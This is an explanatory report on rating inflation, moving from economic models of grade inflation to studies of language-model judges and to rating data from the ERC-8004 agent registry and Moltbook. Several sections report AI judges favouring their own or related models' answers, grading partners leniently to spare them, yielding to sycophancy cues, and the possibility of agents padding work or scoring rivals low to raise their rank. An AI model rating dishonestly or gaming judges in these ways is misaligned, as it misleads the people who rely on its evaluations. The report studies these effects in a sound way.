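In *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, Chan, Li and Suen (2007) argue that schools inflate grades because employers can't tell whether a school has many good students or just gives easy grades. Their explanation relies on neither lying costs nor a fear of harming students.

In a 2005 draft, Chan and colleagues model grade inflation mathematically. A school has a strong class in some years and a weak one in others, and employers see how many As it awards but not how good the class is. In a weak year the school can award as many As as it would in a strong year, so that some mediocre students pass as good ones. Employers know this happens and pay less for an A from a year with many As, which hurts the good students. The school puts more weight on its good students' wages than on its mediocre students', so it inflates in some weak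 years but not necessarily in all of them.

Suppose 60% of the students are good in a strong year and 40% in a weak one, 30% of years are strong, and the school gives a good student's wage three times the weight of a mediocre student's. The school then inflates grades in 32% of weak years, and in those years a third of its As go to mediocre students. When employers see a year with many As, there is a 57% chance that the class was strong. If half of all years were strong, the school would inflate in 75% of the weak ones. In this model, schools with a good reputation inflate more because employers are more willing to believe their grades.

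The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but it can't, because when a class is weak, the school is tempted to pretend that it is strong. Employers expect this, so when a class really is strong, its good students earn less than they should.

Exaggeration of this kind isn't quite the same as marks rising over time, but Chan and colleagues show how it could become a trend. If good years at different schools tend to coincide, generous grades at one school make generous grades at another more believable. When one school cares less about its best students and starts to inflate more, others can follow, which encourages the first to go further. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) also concludes that inflation is contagious, but for a different reason. In this account, a university that gives a weak student a good grade ignores the damage to the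 average quality of everyone with good grades.

Contagion is the opposite of what happens in the basic model of reflected cost, where other raters' lies reduce the penalty for honesty. One likely reason for the difference is what a rater gains by being generous. An employer on the labour market avoids a penalty, which shrinks as good ratings lose value. A school wants its generous grades to be believed, and generous grades at other schools can make that easier.

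### How higher stakes muddy a signal

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, consider people who can game their own scores, as borrowers do with credit scores and schools do with tests. They differ in the score they would get without gaming and in how easily they can raise it. If everyone could raise their score by the same amount, readers could subtract that amount, as with the raters who all added 2. But readers don't know who is good at gaming, so a high score could reflect skill at gaming or a score that would have been high anyway.

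Higher stakes make this worse because they increase the reward for gaming, so scores depend more on who is good at it. In a simple version, a person's score is their natural score plus their gaming ability multiplied by the stakes and by the weight that readers give to scores. Suppose natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. When the stakes are zero, all the variation in scores comes from natural scores. When the stakes are 2, half of it does, and when they are 10, only a fifth does. Readers give scores less weight as the stakes rise, which reduces the reward for gaming and makes the decline less steep than it would otherwise be.

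For ratings, gaming ability would include being good at charming raters or persistent in asking them to change a bad mark. A well-rated agent could then be either reliable or good at getting ratings. Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more people see a score can make it less useful to those who could already see it. This may have happened to the private ratings on the labour market, which were candid while only the platform used them and became more generous when the platform showed them to employers.

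### When to expect inflation

These theories give raters different motives, but all require three conditions. The rating must affect what happens to the rated agent, whoever controls the rating must benefit when it is high, and the reward for accuracy must be too small to offset that benefit. These conditions are enough to make ratings inflate. Inflated ratings lose information only if they also reach the top of the scale, or if those relying on them can't tell how much a particular rating is exaggerated.

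| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The rating affects the rated agent | See whether relying parties choose or pay an agent differently when only its rating changes |
| The rater benefits from giving a high rating | Ask for a rating of the same work in confidence and for publication, and compare the two |
| Accuracy earns too little | Find out whether anyone compares ratings with later results, and what a rater loses by being wrong |
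| Ratings reach the top of the scale | Submit work of clearly different quality and count how often all of it gets the top mark |
| Relying parties can't see how much a rating exaggerates | Have many raters judge the same work, and see whether relying parties can predict who will be generous |

All of these checks can be applied to a rater that isn't a person and doesn't feel guilt. Comparing confidential and published ratings is especially useful because it helps separate two kinds of leniency. If a rater is strict in confidence and generous in public, it is responding to consequences, which a platform may be able to change. If it is equally generous in both, the cause is more likely to be poor judgment or a habit of praising, and hiding its ratings from the rated agent probably won't make it stricter.

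## Do AI models judge other AI models too generously?

Human raters are often lenient because they want to avoid the complaints and guilt that follow a bad rating. A language model that grades a stranger's work usually faces no complaints, but it could still be lenient for four reasons. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which may teach them to please. A model may favour text that resembles its own. It may go easier on an agent that a bad grade would harm. And its owner may tell it to be generous because the owner gains from the result.

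### Leniency or poor judgment?

Researchers call a model that grades other models' work a judge. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the average scores that judges gave each other mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The paper attributes these high scores to the quality of the work, but as with freelancers' scores, a high average isn't enough to tell whether the work was good or the judges were generous.

Answers of known quality allow a clearer test. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models rate a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the judges could also see the correct answer, and had slightly different instructions, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Without the answer key, the judges were too generous to wrong answers and too harsh on right ones.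 This pattern reflects poor judgment more than leniency, although either makes ratings less informative.

Weak models can be very lenient because they can't tell good work from bad. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models whether responses agreed with reference answers. Under one of their prompts, the smallest model accepted 88% of the right responses and 79% of the wrong ones. Its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, close to that of the lenient rater in the first section. A model with 26 times as many parameters made so few errors that its approval had a ratio of at least 10.

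### Twelve models grading each other

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, had 12 models set questions, answer them and grade the answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each wrote 35 questions on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. All 12 then answered all 420 questions, and every model scored every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers ranked the models by the 55,440 scores the models gave each other, excluding self-scores. For this ranking, the researchers hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the answers.

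Most models scored their own answers higher than the other models scored them, although for several the gap was near zero or negative. A model that is generous to everyone will also score its own answers higher than its peers do, so the gap isn't a clean measure of self-preference.

Higher-ranked models tended to grade more strictly. The correlation between a model's rank score and the average mark it gave others was −0.685. Better models may notice more mistakes. The best model may also give lower marks because it doesn't grade its own answers, so the set it grades is slightly weaker than the sets the others grade. With 12 models, though, a one-point lead in quality should lower the average mark a model gives by only about a tenth of a point. Margalit and colleagues treat the correlation as a description of these 12 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about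 −0.9 to −0.2.

The models' scores were still informative. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model's average score from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy. The correlation was 0.54 for the scores models gave themselves. On 611 maths problems, the correlation for peers' scores was 0.87.

Scores for single answers were less reliable. One of the researchers graded a sample of answers to the models' own questions, and across 540 of them, the researcher's grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the models' average scores. The researcher gave at least 7 out of 10 to 90% of the answers they could assess, so many of the models' high marks were probably deserved. Anyone relying on such ratings can therefore learn a lot from an agent's average over hundreds of tasks, but much less from its rating on one.

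### Preference for their own answers

A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To check for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the model's score with a separate estimate of the answer's quality. Another way is to have different judges score the same answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

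| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answers | Extra points it gave its own answers (scale 0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The two columns measure different things. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It apparently scores all the models strictly, but itself less strictly than the rest. Its scores alone would suggest that it underrates its own answers.

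The 1.22 figure slightly overstates the favouritism, because when a judge moves its own answer up, the other seven move down. This accounts for about an eighth of the gap. Doctors also haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the comparison shows that judges disagree in their own favour, but not which of them is right.

Self-preference doesn't seem to come from knowing which model wrote an answer. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the list of grading criteria also made little difference. Judges may instead be responding to style or ways of reasoning they share with the answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports self-preference when judges grade against a checklist, and finds it stronger when a judge recognises the work as its own.

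Not all models favor their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did, and self-preference bias ranged from −38% to +90%.

### Preference for related models

An agent will rarely need to rate itself, but it may often rate an agent that runs on a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models for favoritism toward related models. Judges compared pairs of answers from different families, and no judge saw its own work. Each family's answers got more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7.

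Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than other judges did. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is simpler but misleading. It made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Much of the effect may come from familiarity. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment about twice as much probability in related models' answers as in other models' answers. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim the reduction proves familiarity is the cause. Controlling for people's opinions of the answers didn't reduce the effect, so better quality probably doesn't explain it.

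Ansari and colleagues found that models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than unrelated models did, but this figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. They say their design can't separate favoring oneself from favoring a relative. However, each answer was judged by the model that wrote it, one related model and six unrelated ones, so the two published averages imply a rough split. Compared with unrelated judges, the model that wrote an answer ranked it about 1.4 places higher, and its relative ranked it about 1.15 places higher. If that is right, keeping agents from rating themselves removes only part of the problem.

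AI judges do not always favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers tasks with images and text, reports that Qwen-based models favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge chose work by Qwen models 2.78 percentage points less often than other judges did.

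Some judges may favour AI-written text in general. Ansari and colleagues cite Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), who found that judges could prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, largely because of their length and language. In one experiment, long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher, though longer answers may also have been more complete. An agent could exploit a preference for length by padding its work.

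### Training, sympathy and owners

Only indirect evidence suggests that training models to please people makes them lenient judges. Training on people's approval is known to risk sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that judges are vulnerable to it. On four sets of subjective questions, judges whose prompts contained a cue meant to trigger sycophancy were right between 24% and 58.5% of the time. This shows that a prompt can sway a judge, but not that training is the cause, or that judges are lenient without such a cue.

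A judge that tries to please needn't be lenient, because the person it is trying to please may want strict marks. Margalit and colleagues, for example, told judges to use the full range of scores and avoid clustering at 7 and 8. The large differences in strictness between judges suggest that approval training doesn't have a uniform effect, although all the judges could still share some leniency. A better test would compare the same model's ratings before and after this training, using answers of known quality.

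Experiments provide more direct evidence of concern for the rated agent. Models graded a partner above its performance when a low grade would have made the partner lose its place, and a replication found them similarly lenient towards human colleagues. This leniency is the closest parallel to an employer's guilt, and it probably occurs only when the judge knows what a bad grade will do. The models that Margalit and Ansari and their colleagues tested had no reason to think a low score would harm anyone, so those experiments would have missed it.

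An owner's instructions could matter more than any of these, because agents are built to follow them. A company could tell its agent to praise the company's other products or mark down a competitor's. Margalit and colleagues didn't test this, since their judges were told to grade on quality and had nothing to gain. They point out that excluding self-ratings doesn't stop an agent from raising its own rank by giving rivals low scores. An owner may not need to give instructions, because it can choose a model that is already generous. It is still unclear how often current models would refuse to give a dishonest rating.

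### What happens when judges see other opinions

An agent may read what others think before it gives a rating, for example when it votes on Moltbook. Guerra and colleagues tested how this affects a judge's ratings. They had models answer a question, read the simulated views of six named people and answer again. The views were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once without the six views and once with them. Since the answer was the same both times, any consistent change in the rating came from the judge.

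Correct views raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. On TruthfulQA, six correct views multiplied the odds of a higher rating from Mistral-7B by about 1.9, and six wrong views divided them by the same amount. For Gemma-2-9B, correct views lowered the odds by about 28% and wrong ones raised them by 39%. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern as Gemma, but more weakly. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed on TruthfulQA and followed Mistral's pattern on two other sets of questions.

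A platform that averaged these judges' ratings might see little change, because their shifts would partly cancel out. With only one judge, its ratings could rise or fall depending on the judge. The six views were answers to the question rather than ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges copy earlier ratings.

The views also affected the models' own answers. On TruthfulQA, the estimated probability that a model's second answer endorsed a particular wrong answer averaged 14% with no views, 33% after six wrong views and 9% after six correct ones. Agents that confer before rating may therefore spread mistakes more readily than they correct them.

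### Leniency that can be subtracted

How much harm a lenient judge does depends on whether it is lenient to everyone. Awuni and colleagues' analysis suggests a useful way to break a rating into parts:

rating = overall average + the judge's usual generosity + the agent's quality + anything extra this judge gives this agent

If the extra part is zero, a relying party can estimate the judge's usual generosity and subtract it, as with the raters in the first section who all added 2. This fails when the leniency depends on who is judged. Suppose agent X deserves a 7 and agent Y a 6, and a judge adds 2 only for agents from its own family, including Y. It gives X a 7 and Y an 8. Subtracting its average generosity of 1 point gives 6 and 7, which leaves the wrong agent ahead. To correct this, the relying party would have to know how the judge treats each family.

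When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was, no model moved more than two places. This is unsurprising, because nearly every judge had graded nearly every model, so a strict judge lowered everyone's average by about the same amount. In an open market, different agents have different raters, and an agent could look worse simply because its raters were strict. Correcting for strictness would matter more there, but it would work only if enough agents had raters in common.

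### Why many copies are not many opinions

Asking more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of *n* raters makes errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent raters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 raters and a correlation *r* of 0.3, the effective number of raters is 100/30.7, or about three. Adding more raters can never raise it above 1/*r*.

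| Correlation between errors | 10 raters count as | 100 raters count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ratings from copies of one model are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez asked each of their models to judge the same item ten times, with some randomness in its output. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlations among repeated judgments were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A thousand agents running on the same model could therefore give a product a thousand approvals that contain little more information than one. Different instructions or experience might make the agents' errors less alike, but this experiment didn't test that.

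A panel of different models is less reliable as a judge than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

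Some of this correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The tasks had fixed answers, so errors might be less alike when judges assess longer, open-ended work. People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less so. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

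Larger panels run into the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as only about two when the test was whether each answer was right or wrong, and as 2.3 to 3.8 when the test was how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion.

It is unclear how much a panel gains by mixing model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and that 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each included models from two different companies. Choosing models by how their errors overlap may work better. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members of each small panel, swapping strong models that duplicated each other for weaker ones. This raised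 their measure of the panels' diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

Correlated errors also make combining lenient approvals less informative. With a correlation of 0.39, the twelve approvals in the first section's example would count as about 2.3 independent ones, and their combined likelihood ratio would be roughly 1.2 instead of 3.1.

The formula covers only errors that vary from one case to another. If every rater adds 2 points to every score, the correlation between their errors stays the same, but the average is 2 points too high however many raters there are.

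## What has happened where AI agents already rate each other?

The experiments in the last section asked models for honest ratings and gave them nothing to gain from false ones. In public rating systems, it is often unclear who is rating or why, and a good rating may be worth money. Two such systems, ERC-8004 and Moltbook, have produced detailed records since early 2026. ERC-8004 is an open registry where accounts rate AI agents, and on Moltbook agents vote on one another's posts.

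### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can secretly change. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within a week.

The standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry records feedback. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a second party repeating the job, but it was not yet in use on these blockchains in mid-May 2026.

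To rate an agent, an account sends a number and can add two tags to label what the number measures and a link to a file with evidence. The registry rejects feedback only from the agent's registered owner and operators, so any other account can rate the agent without having used it, for a transaction fee.

A draft of the standard published by Ethereum had two rules that the live version lacks. Scores had to be between 0 and 100, and clients needed the agent's signed permission to leave feedback. The permission rule would have stopped strangers from rating an agent, but it would also have let agents choose their own raters. The draft warned that even with this rule, someone with many accounts could inflate the reputation of fake agents.

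The standard was meant to make feedback public and give it a common format. Others were expected to build the services that would combine it into scores and work out which reviewers to trust. The registry can calculate an agent's average rating, but whoever asks for it must list the reviewers to include. This requirement protects only those who already know which reviewers are honest.

### Who and what got rated

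In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and feedback on all three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
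| Records per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Most registered agents were placeholders. Of these, 49,187 shared one stock description of a trading agent, and almost all of those were on BNB Smart Chain. Placeholders received ratings too. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41%, had no link to a description file, so nobody could use the registry to find out what they did or how to contact them.

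Few agents had enough reviewers for their scores to mean much. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David counted each agent's reviewers on that blockchain up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had none, 1,473 had one, and 35 had more than four. By comparison, Hui and colleagues' model of eBay needed 25 transactions to classify sellers reliably.

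OB-David also found that registered agents rarely rated each other and that most feedback came from ordinary accounts. Either a person or a program can control an ordinary account, so these records are weak evidence of how AI models judge one another, though better evidence of what happens to a rating system that anyone can write to. People replying to the post pointed out that agents may also assess each other privately. OB-David agreed that the Ethereum data may miss a good deal, largely because fees there are high, and noted that agents are much more active on other blockchains such as Base.

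### Numbers on different scales

The registry accepts almost any number and lets reviewers make up their own tags. Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers used it for many different measurements.

| Tag | Blockchain | Records | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 65 to 95, median 70 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 3 to 100, median 4 |
| reachable | Ethereum | 268 | mostly 1, but up to 65 |
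| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | always 1 |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | always 0 |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 50 to 4,971 |

An average across these tags is meaningless. An agent that scores 90 for personality and passes a yes-or-no test, recorded as 1, would average 45.5. Looking at one tag at a time doesn't always help, because some reviewers apparently used the "review" tag for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

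Ratings under some tags may have stopped being informative. Every "miner-vouch" record has the value 1, so the value can't separate good agents from bad ones. The existence of a record could still be informative if reviewers vouch only for agents they trust, but we can't tell from the values alone whether they do.

Xiong and colleagues also compared scores for agents whose files listed registrations on more than one blockchain. For 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between their average scores on the two chains was 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. For 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

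If both sets of scores measured reliability well, they should agree more than this. But the scores on BNB Smart Chain were nearly identical, which would weaken any correlation, and reviewers on the two blockchains may have been measuring different things. The matching registrations also came from the agents' own files, and nobody had verified them.

### How many ratings it takes to change a score

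A single extreme rating can cancel out all of an agent's other ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one more rating, of about −155,000, would bring its average down to 0.

Ignoring numbers outside the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but someone could still raise a score by adding top ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and relying parties want an average of at least *t*. If the highest possible rating is *M*, then *k* extra top ratings bring the average to

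(*nm* + *kM*) / (*n* + *k*)

This reaches *t* when *k* is at least

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (*M* − *t*)

rounded up to a whole number. With four ratings averaging 80, a threshold of 90 and a maximum of 100, *k* is 4 × 10/10, or four. The eight ratings then add up to 720 and average exactly 90. An agent with 40 ratings averaging 80 would need 40 more, and raising the threshold to 95 would increase the number for the first agent from four to 12.

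Agents in the registry had so few ratings that a few extra top ratings could give most of them a high score. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each blockchain, one extra top rating was enough to raise the median agent to 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

The median cost of getting an agent to 90 was therefore the fee for one rating, which was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median total received was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating.

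That comparison is only a rough guide to the profit from cheating. A better score brings an agent some extra business, which may be worth much less than its total earnings so far. On the other hand, the earnings totals leave out payments the researchers couldn't trace to a particular agent. The fee is tiny either way, but so were most agents' earnings. It isn't clear what anyone gained by posting thousands of ratings.

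### Whether reviewers had used the agents

Very little of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% of records had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. The figure was 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Reviewers might have paid for a service without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues checked payment histories on Base. They looked for the type of transfer that x402 uses, a system that lets software pay for online services in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent one to anyone, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

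The other reviewers didn't necessarily invent their ratings. Some agents may be free or accept other kinds of payment, and a program can check whether an agent is online without buying anything. But someone relying on the ratings can't tell these reviewers from ones who have never used the agent. A later section examines one possible remedy, requiring proof of payment.

### Could the Sybil test catch honest reviewers?

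A Sybil identity is one of many accounts secretly run by the same party. A new account needs currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer, who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged any two reviewers whose trails led back to the same account. This test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

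Honest reviewers could easily fail this test. People often get their first currency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they describe no exclusion for the ordinary accounts that exchanges can use to pay customers. If 400 strangers withdrew money from one such account and each wrote an honest review, the test would flag all 400.

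Platforms that set up agents for their users could cause the same problem. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 new agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform like this also gave its users their first currency, those users would all appear connected.

The few records with proof of payment provide a partial check. On Base, 669 records included a payment code that the researchers could look up. All but one of these payments went to the same marketplace's escrow account, which holds a client's money until a job is finished. This indicates that the payments were real, but the test still flagged 92.6% of records with proof of payment, the same share as for records without any evidence.

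The result has at least two possible explanations. Fraudsters may have hired their own agents to make their reviews look genuine, getting most of the money back. Or the test may have flagged real customers whose accounts had a common funder. Xiong and colleagues treat the result as a sign that proof of payment is unreliable, but it could equally be a sign that the test is unreliable.

The test can also miss fake reviewers. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, so the test's exclusion for contracts would have kept it from flagging them. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found the group by tracing the contract's funding back to the operator.

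The accounts' behavior is more convincing evidence than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, which was about 74% of all feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of these records had a score of 70. On Ethereum, nine accounts with one funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

The Ethereum group looks like promotion. The larger group could be a company's automated testing rather than fraud, but even then its 21,863 records are closer to one opinion than to thousands. So the flagged shares are best treated as estimates of how many reviewers may not be independent, rather than how many are dishonest.

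### Fabrication or leniency?

Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged feedback and recalculated each agent's score. Many agents had no feedback left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged record | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents that lost some feedback but kept the rest | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
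| Median change in these agents' scores | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Mean change in these agents' scores | −10.9 | +11.5 | +5.2 |

Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered scores on Ethereum, hardly changed the median score on Base, and raised scores on BNB Smart Chain, where the flagged ratings were lower than the others. This suggests that the flagged reviewers were not simply too generous. On Ethereum, the drop was larger for agents with a valid file and a listed service, the ones a client would be most likely to hire. Their median drop was 15.9 points.

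The main problem in the registry was therefore fabricated, or at least mass-produced, ratings rather than lenient ones. Someone using the ratings can correct for a generous reviewer by subtracting the reviewer's usual inflation. That doesn't work when one operator produces nearly all of an agent's ratings, because they may not reflect any real judgment.

The score changes are weaker evidence than the number of agents left without feedback. They cover only the agents that kept at least one rating, 4% of those affected on BNB Smart Chain and 10% on Base. Some of the increases may also come from mixing different rating scales. Suppose an agent has an honest score of 80 and a flagged record of 0 from a yes-or-no tag. Removing the flagged record raises its average from 40 to 80, even though nobody rated it harshly.

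The remaining reviewers may also have been lenient. Nobody has measured how well the rated agents work, so there is no way to tell whether an unflagged score of 90 was deserved.

### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook provides more direct evidence about AI raters, because its voters are AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. The posts had received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes (0.6% of the number of upvotes), and 99.1% of posts had no downvotes. On Reddit, a similar site for people, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes.

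Agents gave few upvotes, even though the near absence of downvotes looks like extreme leniency. About 54% of posts and 97% of comments had no upvotes, so this isn't ceiling compression, in which nearly everything gets the top mark. But when agents almost never downvote, a post that many of them read and disliked looks the same as one that nobody read.

Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain the missing downvotes, although it is a likely cause of rating inflation among people. Agents that rarely deal with each other again have little reason to fear it. When one agent responded to another, the other responded back in only 3.3% of cases. Among agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had become inactive by two days before the study ended.

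The platform's instructions seem to matter more. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, these agents download a checklist from Moltbook and work through it. Moltbook also gives agents general advice, such as upvoting good posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the instruction files to see what happened when the files changed. Agents ignored the advice to upvote until it became a step in the checklist, but new limits on posting changed their behaviour immediately. After the platform redesigned the checklist in early March, daily posts halved.

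Each change to the instructions applied to everyone at once, so other events could have contributed to these shifts. But the researchers identified six such changes, and coincidence is less likely to explain a pattern across several of them.

If agents vote by following a checklist, the platform can inflate votes by editing it, for example by telling every agent to upvote three posts per visit. Upvotes would then rise without any improvement in the posts. Agents that all read the same checklist could change their standards together within half an hour, whereas employers on the freelance market changed theirs one at a time over several years.

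Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the votes don't indicate quality, but part of their evidence is weak. They found that a post's upvotes had a correlation of only 0.06 with its length and 0.02 with whether it contained a link. A long post isn't necessarily a good one, though. The counts are also very uneven, since most posts had no upvotes and one had 7,858, and a few extreme values can dominate an ordinary correlation. The near-zero correlation between upvotes and trustworthiness, described in the first section, is more direct evidence, although it relied on a language model's judgment.

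Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments (0.32). The researchers suggest that early upvotes make a post more visible, which brings more comments and then more upvotes. If so, a high upvote count partly reflects luck in the first few minutes.

Some reputations on Moltbook don't seem to come from agents' votes on posts. Each agent has a reputation score called karma, and the agent with the most had about 235,000 points but only four posts. If an upvote is worth one point, four posts as popular as the most upvoted one in the data would have earned about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the platform or someone else outside the normal voting process gave these accounts their karma. An agent that used karma to decide whom to trust would therefore rank some accounts highly for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

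### Do relying parties act on ratings?

These systems show how agents and accounts produce ratings, but not whether anyone relies on those ratings. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether a manipulated score brought an agent more business or cost a client money. OB-David found that more active agents had better reputations on Ethereum, even after adjusting for other differences. OB-David thinks it is more likely that agents with more interactions had more chances to receive feedback, but the same pattern could appear if clients preferred well-rated agents.

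If clients mostly ignore the registry's scores, false ratings do little harm for now, and honest reviewers have little reason to take part. If clients started to use the scores, they could become more valuable, but manipulating them would become more valuable too. At the fees recorded in spring 2026, a thousand fake ratings on Base would cost less than three dollars.

Software companies already have a reason to care what agents recommend. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) covers 16,893 sessions in which three coding agents chose and installed tools for a software project. In one example, a beginner and a senior engineer each asked a different agent for a database, and both agents picked Neon. The beginner's agent gave reasons such as a free tier and simple installation. Both users accepted the suggestion.

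Armature also quotes the hosting company Vercel, which reported in April 2026 that coding agents started over 30% of its deployments (launches of new or updated software). A product that agents recommend can therefore gain many customers who never compare it with alternatives.

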